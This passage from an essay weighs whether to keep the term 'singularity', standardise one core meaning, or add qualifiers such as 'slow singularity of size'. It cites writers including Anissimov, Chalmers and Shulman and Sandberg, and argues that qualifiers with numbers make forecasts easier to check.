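The best reason to keep the word "singularity" is that a replacement may not remove the ambiguity. "Intelligence explosion" is the obvious candidate, but people would argue about whether an explosion has to be fast, as the EA Forum's definition requires. "Superintelligence" avoids that problem because it describes a level of ability, but it leaves out self-improvement. Readers of Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers would also still need to understand the old word.

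### Keeping one core sense

Other writers want everyone to agree on one meaning. Michael Anissimov, quoted on Singularity Weblog, urged people to use what he considered the original definition, greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress. He objected to people including life extension, nanotechnology and flying cars. A shared definition would let people compare forecasts directly and help sceptics address the claim that supporters are making.

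But people who want a core sense disagree about what it is. Anissimov had earlier defined the singularity as transhuman intelligence, without the acceleration. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. They expected accelerating progress to cause this change, but their description doesn't mention pace, so the slow case could qualify. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, instead connects the word with technological acceleration driven by AI. Chalmers first left speed out of his definition, then added it in his reply to critics.

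Astronomers had a similar disagreement about whether Pluto is a planet, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition. Nobody has the authority to hold such a vote about the singularity. A company can use whatever definition it likes to announce that the singularity has begun, and other people can only ask what the company means by the word.

### Qualifying it

The remaining proposal is to keep the word but specify the kind of singularity. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, added a qualifier for the possibility that software, not hardware, delays human-level AI. One could similarly call the slow case a "slow singularity of size". This would show that the process ends in superintelligence without suggesting that it is fast, and would still connect the case to the older literature.

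The main difficulty is that people misread or omit qualifiers. People use "slow takeoff" in nearly opposite senses, even though it has a qualifier. A newspaper might shorten "slow singularity of size" to "singularity" in a headline.

Qualifiers are still the most practical of the three proposals, because a writer can use them without waiting for others to agree. They work best when they include numbers. A forecaster could write, "Machines will be 100 times as capable as people in about 180 years, and the percentage growth in their capability will fall throughout." Readers would still need to know how the forecaster measures capability, but they could check the forecast without deciding whether to call such growth a singularity.
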